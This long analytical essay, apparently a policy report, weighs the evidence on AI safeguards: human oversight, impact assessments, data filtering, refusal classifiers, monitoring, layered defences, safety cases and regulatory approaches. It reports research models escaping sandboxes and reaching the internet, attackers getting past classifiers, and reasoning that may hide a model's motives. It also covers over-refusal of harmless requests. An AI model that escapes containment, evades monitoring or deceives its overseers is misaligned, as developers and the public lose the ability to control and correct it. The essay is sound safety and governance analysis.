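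A simple calculation shows how demanding the task is. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases. A reviewer catches half of these errors, which is a good deal better than nothing, but also overturns 1% of the correct decisions. The final error rate is:

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0198, or 1.98%

If a system makes 49 correct decisions for each wrong one, a reviewer who only rarely overturns a correct decision can still introduce almost as many errors as they fix. As a system becomes more accurate, its overseer must too, or the review will do more harm than good. The review may still be worthwhile if wrongly approving a case is much worse than wrongly refusing one.

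Green's second objection is that oversight rules give "a false sense of security". An agency can adopt a faulty system on the grounds that a person will check it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Under Local Law 144, an employer may similarly escape the duty to audit its software by describing it as one of several factors a recruiter weighs, even if the recruiter nearly always agrees with it.

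Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review its case. This would get many untested safeguards tested, but it would also delay systems that might have helped people.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest tests of whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In the study, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 528 people in Italy and Germany first acted as applicants. They added numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay.

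The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other details, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither, which made them somewhat less accurate. The lending model's accuracy fell from 92% to 85%.

Finally, in one experiment, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a fair model and 477 to receive advice from a generic model. They warned the last group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed that model's reasons, which could include two minus signs beside a woman's gender.

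The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory generic one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. The European Commission (2025) concludes that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

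Oversight failed to prevent discriminatory outcomes in this experiment, but it may have reduced them. The professionals followed the advice only loosely, choosing an applicant about 55% of the time even when the model graded that person two points higher. No group let the model decide alone, so its bias with and without a human can't be compared, but people who ignored the model so often probably reduced the effect of its bias. They also reduced the effect of its useful predictions, and earned no more with advice than without it.

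Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people used their discretion to favour applicants who matched their own preferences. Their results support this only in part, since those preferences had about the same influence with or without an AI model. The stakes were also low, as earnings averaged about six euros in human resources and less in banking. In real hiring, a manager might be more careful, or more reluctant to contradict software the company has paid for. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

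### When oversight has helped

Oversight has a better record where people have information that the system lacks. At a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused software to show staff incorrect risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could draw on the call and the family's records. The professionals in the European experiment saw only the details the model had used, so they had little basis for correcting it.

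A University of Washington experiment suggests that preparation can slightly reduce bias in hiring decisions made with AI advice. Participants picked three of five job candidates, with advice from simulated AI systems that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased about race. Their choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations. Whether this modest laboratory effect would last through months of routine screening is untested.

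Both findings predate 2026, and no study from this year appears to show that human oversight reduces discrimination in a working decision system. Agencies therefore have to test their own overseers, as airports already do by inserting images of fake weapons among the X-rays that security staff examine. Utah could do the same in its prescription pilot by inserting some renewals with known faults and measuring how many the physician catches. Without such a test, a high rate of agreement between physician and software could mean either that the software is accurate or that the physician has stopped paying attention.

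### Explanations

Lawmakers often require explanations so that overseers can spot bad reasoning and people can challenge decisions about themselves. The evidence on whether explanations help overseers is discouraging. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. The European professionals also had explanations, which showed the model's bias very plainly. But everyone who received a model's advice also received explanations, so the study cannot show whether people would have discriminated more without them.

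Explanations may be more useful to the person affected, who knows facts the system may have wrong. A rejected borrower who learns that the bank's model relied on an old debt can prove she has paid it. But explanations are poorly suited to revealing bias between groups, because each covers only one person's case. There seems to be no good measurement of how many wrong decisions explanations help people overturn.

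### Impact assessments

An impact assessment requires an organisation to list the harms a system might cause, and its plans for preventing them, before using the system. Canada's federal government has one of the longest-running schemes. Its departments fill in a questionnaire about each automated decision system, and their answers produce a score that places it at one of four levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as outside review and a human decision-maker.

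An assessment might prevent harm by making officials think about a problem while it is still easy to fix, or by persuading them to abandon a bad project. But the organisation that wants the system usually completes the assessment. It may understate the risks, and it may depend on the vendor for facts. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines this dependence on vendors by looking at the reports they write about their own products for public-sector buyers. An assessment also offers little protection against unforeseen harms.

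No study appears to have measured whether impact assessments reduce harm, which makes them the least tested of these safeguards. A government could test them by requiring them first in randomly chosen departments, then comparing how often people successfully appeal against automated decisions in those departments and in the others. It would need to keep the appeal procedure the same in every department, because an easier procedure would raise the number of successful appeals even if the decisions were no worse.

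## Do safeguards on general-purpose models work?

Researchers have tested safeguards on general-purpose models more thoroughly than impact assessments or human oversight, mostly by trying to get past them and counting how often they succeed. Developers usually combine several safeguards. They filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen what users send and what the model writes, monitor how people use it, and limit who gets access. Most of these measures make misuse harder, but skilled testers with enough time have usually found a way past them.

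### Filtering training data

A model is less likely to help with an attack if its training data never covered the subject. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored only 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

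The effect may be small because filtering the later training data would not remove what the base model had already learned. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch on data from which they had filtered out material on biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, including further training on 300 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of text about biological threats. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might look up what its developer had removed.

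Hacking is harder to filter than biological weapons because programmers need to understand attacks to secure their own software. A model that scores lower on hacking may also be less useful to them. Filtering has an advantage over the other safeguards when a company publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's screens and train it to stop refusing, but restoring missing knowledge takes more work.

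### Refusals and screening

Developers train a model to refuse by grading its replies to harmful requests and adjusting it to make approved replies more likely. The model keeps the dangerous knowledge, so this safeguard fails whenever someone phrases a harmful request so that it does not trigger a refusal.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get past its refusals. Its refusal training blocked only 14% of them. When they added classifiers, which are separate models that read the prompts and replies and block dangerous ones, the share blocked rose to more than 95%. Ordinary harmful requests are easier to refuse than these prompts, so the 14% understates how well refusal training works against casual users.

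The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A later version, which Anthropic researchers describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), needs much less computing power and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Refusal training has a similar drawback. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested popular models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and found that models that refused more of the truly harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

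When Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers in February 2025, 339 people took part, and four of them got past all eight levels of the challenge within about a week. The success rate was low, but one person who succeeds can help others get past the classifiers by sharing the method.

Some developers' safeguards are weaker. When the British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3 after its release in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

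### Monitoring use and limiting access

Screening stops a single message or reply, whereas monitoring can reveal a pattern across many. Monitoring is difficult mainly because misuse is rare. Suppose one session in 100,000 involves misuse, and a detector catches 90% of those sessions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10 million sessions, it will flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, far too many for people to read.

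A second, more careful check can reduce the number of flagged sessions that investigators must review. If it catches 90% of the harmful sessions that reach it and passes on 1% of the harmless ones, investigators will receive 81 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. The second check misses nine harmful sessions but makes the workload manageable. OpenAI monitors its models in similar stages. Detectors that use little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token and refer anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

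Some of these checks rely on the model's written reasoning, which may be misleading. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that a model's reasoning does not always reflect its actual motivations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make this less likely.

Developers can also withhold a model from most people. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models first to selected partners. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that OpenAI offers its strongest cybersecurity and life-science capabilities only to professionals it has vetted. It is hard to measure how many attacks this prevents, because nobody can count the people who would have misused a model if they had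 been given access.

Much of the burden of safeguards falls on legitimate users. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have only "a brief period" in which AI gives them an advantage over attackers, and any defender who waits for approval loses some of that time. The protection is also temporary, because restricting access to a model achieves little once a model with published weights can do the same things. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks in July, but its successor was far more capable three months later.

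### The arithmetic of layers

Because each safeguard has weaknesses, developers stack them, an approach known as defence in depth. Suppose an attempt at misuse has to get past three layers, each of which misses 10% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, meaning that getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next, the share that gets through all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

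If all three layers instead share one weakness, an attempt that exploits it will pass every layer, and the combined miss rate can approach 10%. That is about 100 times the rate in the other case, yet testing each layer separately would give the same three results in both.

Layers can fail together even without a shared fault, because some attackers are more skilled than others. In the following invented example, each layer still misses 10% of attempts on average, and for any given attempt, whether one layer fails doesn't affect whether the next one does.

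| Attempts | Share of all attempts | Missed by each layer | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Skilled | 10% | 91% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 7.5% |

The three layers together let through 7.5% of attempts, 75 times the 0.1% that simple multiplication gives. They stop nearly all the crude attempts, but one layer alone would have stopped most of those.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the mathematics of this effect for software in 1985. John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon confirmed the problem in an experiment, in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without consulting one another. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), they report running all the versions on a million inputs. More than one version failed on 1,255 of these inputs, far more often than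 if the versions had failed independently, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

The layers around an AI model have more in common than those programs did. The same company often builds all of them, sometimes by adapting one model to check another, and a harmful request that gets past one layer may get past the next for the same reason. Attackers also learn from their failures and concentrate on whatever works.

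Showing that layers of safeguards fail independently takes a lot of testing. If testers make 1,000 attempts to get past three independent layers that each miss 10%, about 100 attempts will pass the first layer, 10 will also pass the second, and one will pass all three. Only the 10 attempts that passed the first two layers test how well the third works when the others fail. If one of those 10 gets through, the third layer's true miss rate on such attempts could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 45%. Testers can collect more such cases, but the old results become less relevant each time the developer updates a layer.

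Even a true miss rate of 0.1% gives less protection when an attacker can keep trying. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If monitoring leads the company to close the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. Monitoring can therefore be valuable even if it never blocks a message, as long as the attacker cannot easily open another account.

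Bengio and colleagues judge that layering safeguards makes systems more robust but that no combination is perfectly reliable. They also find that systems have become safer overall, because attacks meant to produce harmful output have become more difficult. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute's experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to obtain help with biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Seven hours of expert work would deter most people but not a well-funded group, and each successful attack becomes more dangerous as models grow more capable.

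### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's recent incidents show how layered safeguards can fail outside a laboratory exercise. When its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, one layer was already weaker than usual because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability. Two other barriers, the isolation between agents and the block on internet access, looked separate but depended on the same internal service, which the models used to get past both. OpenAI has since removed some shared services and redesigned its network so that one compromised component should not be enough to reach the internet.

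In August OpenAI also halted some training for two weeks to strengthen its monitoring and security. On 20 September another research model, working as an agent on a search task, got out through a misconfigured part of the network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown system failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Under its August procedures, OpenAI had expected staff to pause such activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

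OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent parts of the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the current arrangements. The company treats containment and monitoring as the main protections during research, because it does not think anyone can yet rely on training alone to make a model behave. Frontier models train without an internet connection, inside three layers of isolation. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job.

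A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It runs on the same servers as the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function, and if the central system breaks down, the models stop too. This is a good remedy for a failed shutdown, but the total time to stop a model also depends on how soon a person or program gives the order.

OpenAI also continually has its strongest models attack the containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. It is better to discover such weaknesses in an exercise, but the results also suggest that the isolation would have failed against a model that tried hard enough. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many weaknesses remain.

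### Safety cases

Testing safeguards separately is not enough to decide whether to go ahead. Offshore operators in the UK make that decision with the help of a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the government began to require after the Piper Alpha explosion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case for an AI system into four components: scope, safety objectives, arguments and evidence.

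For a training run, the scope might be one model with a fixed set of tools, and the objective to keep the chance of an agent reaching the internet below some limit. The developer could argue that the agent would have to defeat two barriers and that monitoring would stop it in time. The evidence could include attack exercises and shutdown drills. A reader can then look for the weakest step. For instance, if the developer multiplies the barriers' miss rates, the reader should ask for evidence that the barriers fail independently.

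OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases on 28 September, during the pause. It wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes what a case has to cover:

- Alignment training: developers must look for flawed tasks that reward bad behaviour, and check whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
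- Containment: they must secure both the sandbox and the infrastructure beneath it, keep attacking them to find faults, and store tamper-proof records of what agents do.
- Monitoring: it must catch known kinds of misbehaviour with few misses, and training must pause automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

Another employee then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. Under the November arrangements, OpenAI also reviews the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

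The dissenting report deals with a known danger, that a safety case can become a defence of a decision the organisation has already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that those who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the hazard that caused the fire.

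Employees who raise concerns can help only if company leaders listen. Months before the July escape, two OpenAI employees warned executives that security was inadequate, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, including a former co-leader of its safety case programme, argue for outside involvement in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that staff need to be free to raise concerns and to work closely with independent experts. They have a personal stake in the dispute, but the warnings that executives ignored support their point. Everyone who can veto a run under OpenAI's guidelines works for OpenAI, which has an interest in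 finishing the run.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the company's safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. AI developers have no theory for predicting when a model will misbehave that is comparable to an aircraft engineer's calculation of the load at which a wing will break, so their evidence comes mostly from tests.

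### What developers can prove

For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes use formal verification, which gives a stronger guarantee than testing. They state a property mathematically and prove that the program has it for every input the statement covers, and a proof-checking program confirms each step. No attacker can then find an exception among those inputs, whereas tests can miss one no matter how many the program passes.

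Such proofs used to take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in a library before the proof would work. One set of proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

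No similar proof yet covers how a general-purpose model behaves, partly because nobody can state exactly what would have to be proved. A memory error has an exact definition, but whether a chemistry answer is harmful depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they will do with it. Proving that a model never writes a particular sentence would be possible in principle but nearly useless, because the same information can be conveyed in countless other ways.

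The size and structure of the models also make proofs difficult. Programmers write ordinary software in parts, each with a purpose, and a proof can follow those parts. Kimi K3's behaviour comes from 2.8 trillion numbers that training adjusted together, and nobody can assign most of them a purpose. Researchers have proved limited properties of much smaller networks, for example that slight changes to an image will not alter the label the network gives it. Those methods become impractical well before networks reach Kimi K3's size. A proof about an agent would also have to describe the websites and other people's computers that the agent acts on.

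Proof could still strengthen the safeguards around a model, because sandboxes, access controls and shutdown systems are ordinary software whose properties engineers can define. A verified sandbox would contain the model whatever it tried, as long as the hardware and settings matched the proof's assumptions. OpenAI's agent escaped its sandbox in September through a faulty network setting, so a proof about the sandbox's code alone would not have stopped it.

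## Whether to wait, act or deploy in stages

Tests and safeguards reduce the danger from an AI system, but governments still can't be sure what it will do once people use it. A government can forbid the system until someone shows that it is safe, allow it until someone shows that it is harmful, or allow limited use and watch the results. People who disagree about these policies often disagree about both values and facts, such as whether anyone would notice the harm in time or could undo it.

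### Precaution

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, and four colleagues argued for precaution only against what they call ruin, meaning harm that could spread through a whole system and from which it could never recover. Cost-benefit analysis works for local harms, because a society can absorb the loss and learn from it, but not for ruin, because no later gain can make up for it and small chances add up. If each of 100 releases carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, the chance that at least one causes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Taleb and his colleagues therefore want anyone whose actions carry such a risk to prove that those actions are safe.

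In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) worries that AI may be dangerous in a way that earlier technologies were not. Cars changed the world without redesigning themselves, he points out, but AI systems may soon build their own successors. He cites an Anthropic co-founder who puts the chance of this by 2028 at 60%.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more drastic bill in Congress. It would pause AI development indefinitely, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and set prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to a hostile account from the R Street Institute, *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

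The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that broad versions of precaution forbid every choice, including doing nothing, because every choice carries some risk. Banning Utah's prescription software, for instance, would prevent wrong renewals but leave some patients without their drugs. Taleb's version largely avoids this objection because it covers only ruin. For the same reason, it is little help in deciding about prescription software or credit models, and it applies to the most capable models only if ruin is a real possibility. Taleb and his colleagues applied their principle to genetically modified crops, which farmers had by then grown for nearly two decades. They did not think that record settled whether the crops could cause ruin, and a few uneventful years of AI use would not settle it for AI either.

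### Permitting innovation until harm is shown

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, starts from the opposite presumption, which he calls "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as the view that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

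An important argument for this position is that regulators hear more about the harm from allowing products than about the harm from forbidding them. A patient harmed by bad software can complain to the state, but a patient whom a forbidden product would have helped doesn't know what they missed. People who are allowed to experiment with AI must still follow existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products.

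In testimony to Congress, Thierer blamed over-regulation for "decimating" Europe's digital technology sector. This is weak evidence, because Europe also differs from the United States in its capital markets, languages and labour laws.

Thierer urged Congress to "act promptly" on AI policy in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), at a hearing on whether the country should have one national strategy or follow California. A year later, he and Nicholas Thielman criticized the Sanders-Casar bill. They noted that Sanders had also proposed paying for public programmes out of AI companies' profits, which a pause would shrink.

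The main weakness of Thierer's rule is that somebody has to show the harm. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal took more than a decade to become public, and applicants whom a credit model rejects unfairly may never find out. Systems that cause harms like these could stay permitted indefinitely. Requiring threats to be near-term and concrete also gives little protection against a rare catastrophe, because the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself.

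### Generating evidence first

California's governor asked for expert advice on AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In the resulting report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that would produce the missing evidence. Developers would disclose more about their safety practices, independent experts would check the developers' claims, and the law would protect both those experts and whistleblowers.

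The report recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older technology. If a model gives dangerous information that anyone can find with a search engine, the marginal risk is small. This test can prevent overreaction, but it requires measuring what people can do with and without the model.

Bommasani and colleagues allow for acting before harm occurs. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause enormous damage without seeing one explode. They also describe how ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts uncertain. Independent experts with access to that work could have given governments grounds to act years earlier.

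Their account of the internet shows what can happen when governments respond only to incidents. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5 and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had long warned about such weaknesses. A court convicted the student, but the weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as the network grew.

A government can use evidence-generating policy to learn more, but it still has to decide what to do in the meantime. The report takes no position on any particular bill. It concludes that inaction would be extremely harmful if the most extreme predictions are right, which it describes as uncertain.

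### When demands for evidence cause delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is essential but object to making all regulation wait for it. They criticise a 2024 article in which Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They also complain that the article did not disclose that five of its authors had ties to industry.

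One of their arguments is that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and unprecedented harms leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes alone cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

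Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. They invite readers to match three quotations to their speakers: a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a physicist opposing climate action in 1990, and members of Congress opposing SB 1047 in 2024. The quotations are hard to tell apart, which shows that such language is easy to misuse. It doesn't show that the members of Congress were wrong, since an argument that others have used as an excuse can still be sound.

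Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as nutrition labeling rules do for food. Not knowing the risks can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because they produce information about those risks. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registering models, documenting shutdown procedures and reporting incidents. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute for AI safety. California has since required some incident reports and protected some whistleblowers.

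Companies may object that 15 sets of documents are a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers had already promised to do much of this work, and that the harm from occasionally making the wrong company register a model is "practically negligible". This reply is convincing for registration but less so for independent risk assessments, which cost more.

More seriously, process rules do not always produce knowledge. New York City requires bias audits, for example, but after years of audits nobody knows whether hiring there has become fairer. Casper and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They propose publishing redacted versions of the documents and letting courts compare a developer's practices with those of its peers, so that developers would face consequences for careless paperwork.

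The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. The California report endorses evidence-generating policy, and Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper both helped write the 2026 international report by Bengio and colleagues. The two sides have not settled how strictly to limit a system while the evidence comes in.

### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for relying less on predicting harms and more on limiting the damage from whatever happens. This approach, resilience, means acting now so that society can withstand later shocks, for instance by funding defences against known threats, building early warning systems and protecting researchers who look for flaws.

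Narayanan and Kapoor reject policies based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, as they did in a July 2024 essay. Forecasters have neither a group of similar past events nor a precise model, so their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This is Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty again. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because many products would then share the same weaknesses.

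They defended this position against Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They argue that an intervention is more extraordinary if it targets anticipated harms, restricts people not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. They accept that restricting access to a model may help briefly. But because models with published weights are only months behind, they think governments should use those months to strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals secure their computers.

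*AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI could have gradual effects at first and still be a break from earlier technologies. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because good defences are even more urgent against an abnormal technology.

Timing is a harder problem for Kapoor and Narayanan, who concede that governments have underinvested in resilience. Hospitals may need years to replace insecure systems, so a few months' delay will not be enough. Building resilience also requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Even a resilient society cannot fully recover from some harms, such as deaths in a pandemic.

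### A two-period example

A small calculation helps show which facts these positions depend on. Suppose using a system brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.2, the system is harmful and also does damage worth 60 in each period. Nobody knows at the start whether it is harmful.

The expected value of one period of full use is 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2. If regulators learn the truth before the second period, they will allow the system only if it is safe, and that period will be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

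| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release that nobody can reverse | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Full release, withdrawn once the harm is known | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| Waiting, if only use reveals the harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting, if laboratory tests reveal the harm | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Release to 10% of users, if that reveals the harm | −0.2 | 8 | 7.8 |

In the third row, regulators learn nothing by waiting. Releasing the system in the second period would still be worth −2, so they keep it off the market.

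Precaution is right when nobody can reverse the release, because releasing the system is then worth −4 and waiting is worth nothing. Thierer's case is much stronger when only use reveals the harm and regulators can withdraw the system, because releasing it is then worth 6. Testing, which Bommasani and colleagues emphasise, is useful when it can settle the question in advance. Resilience reduces the damage. If better defences halved it from 60 to 30, even the irreversible release would be worth 8.

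The trial does almost as well as perfect laboratory tests. The loss is only 0.2, because few people use the system while regulators find out whether it is harmful.

### How much monitoring a trial needs

A real trial may miss the harm. Let q be the probability that the trial catches it if the system is harmful. With probability 0.2 × (1 − q), the system is harmful and the trial raises no alarm. Regulators then release it to everyone, and the second period is worth 10 − 60 = −50. The plan to release after no alarm is therefore worth:

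8 − 10(1 − q)

Subtracting 0.2 for the trial gives the plan a value of 10q − 2.2, which is positive only if q is above 0.22. The plan is worth 6.8 if the trial catches nine harmful systems in ten, and 2.8 if it catches half. If the trial catches only one in ten, the plan is worth −1.2, and the government would do better to keep the system off the market. The value of staged deployment therefore depends on how well the monitoring detects harmful systems.

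The trial has to meet a higher standard when the alternative is a full release that regulators could withdraw. If full use would certainly reveal the harm, that release is worth 6, and the trial beats it only if q is above 0.82. False alarms also reduce the trial's value. If it wrongly stops a quarter of safe systems, it loses 0.25 × 8 = 2, and q must exceed 0.42 for the trial to be worth running at all.

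A trial can catch a harm only if the harm occurs during the trial and somebody recognises it. If a system causes harm once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of including even one case. A trial of 2,500 uses has about a 22% chance, but if people recognise only half the cases, it takes about 5,000 uses to have the same chance of catching one. For the same reason, the renewals that physicians check in Utah's pilot are unlikely to include a very rare fatal mistake.

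Regulators can estimate part of q by planting known faults and counting how many the monitors notice. They can also keep looking for faults once the trial ends. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a permanent reporting system for this purpose. At first it would require reports of only a few severe kinds of event, to avoid flooding officials with poor data.

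Such monitoring needs money and staff. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US government's AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic received $4 billion from Amazon alone. If a regulator cannot afford to monitor a trial, q may be close to zero, whatever the rules require.

### Option value and gradual adoption

In the example, the power to withdraw a fully released system raises its value from −4 to 6. Economists call this kind of benefit option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the case of a planner who can preserve or develop wild land. They assumed that the planner cannot undo development, will later learn more about its benefits, and cares only about the average outcome. Even without any special dislike of risk, this planner should develop less land at first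 than one who ignores this future learning, because development gives up the chance to use the later information.

Arrow and Fisher's planner learns more just by waiting. When a harm shows up only in use, a planner who waits learns nothing, and the argument for holding back can weaken or even reverse. The same holds in the example, where waiting is worth 8 if laboratory tests work and nothing if they don't.

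The option to withdraw also has to exist before anyone needs it. *Radical Optionality*, a paper presented on the Institute for Law & AI's website, applies this idea to government. It assumes a real possibility that AI will change society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments will need years to build institutions that can oversee such systems, so they cannot wait for the systems to appear. Someone who doubts the ten-year figure can still accept part of this argument, because a regulator without staff or legal powers cannot withdraw even an ordinary product.

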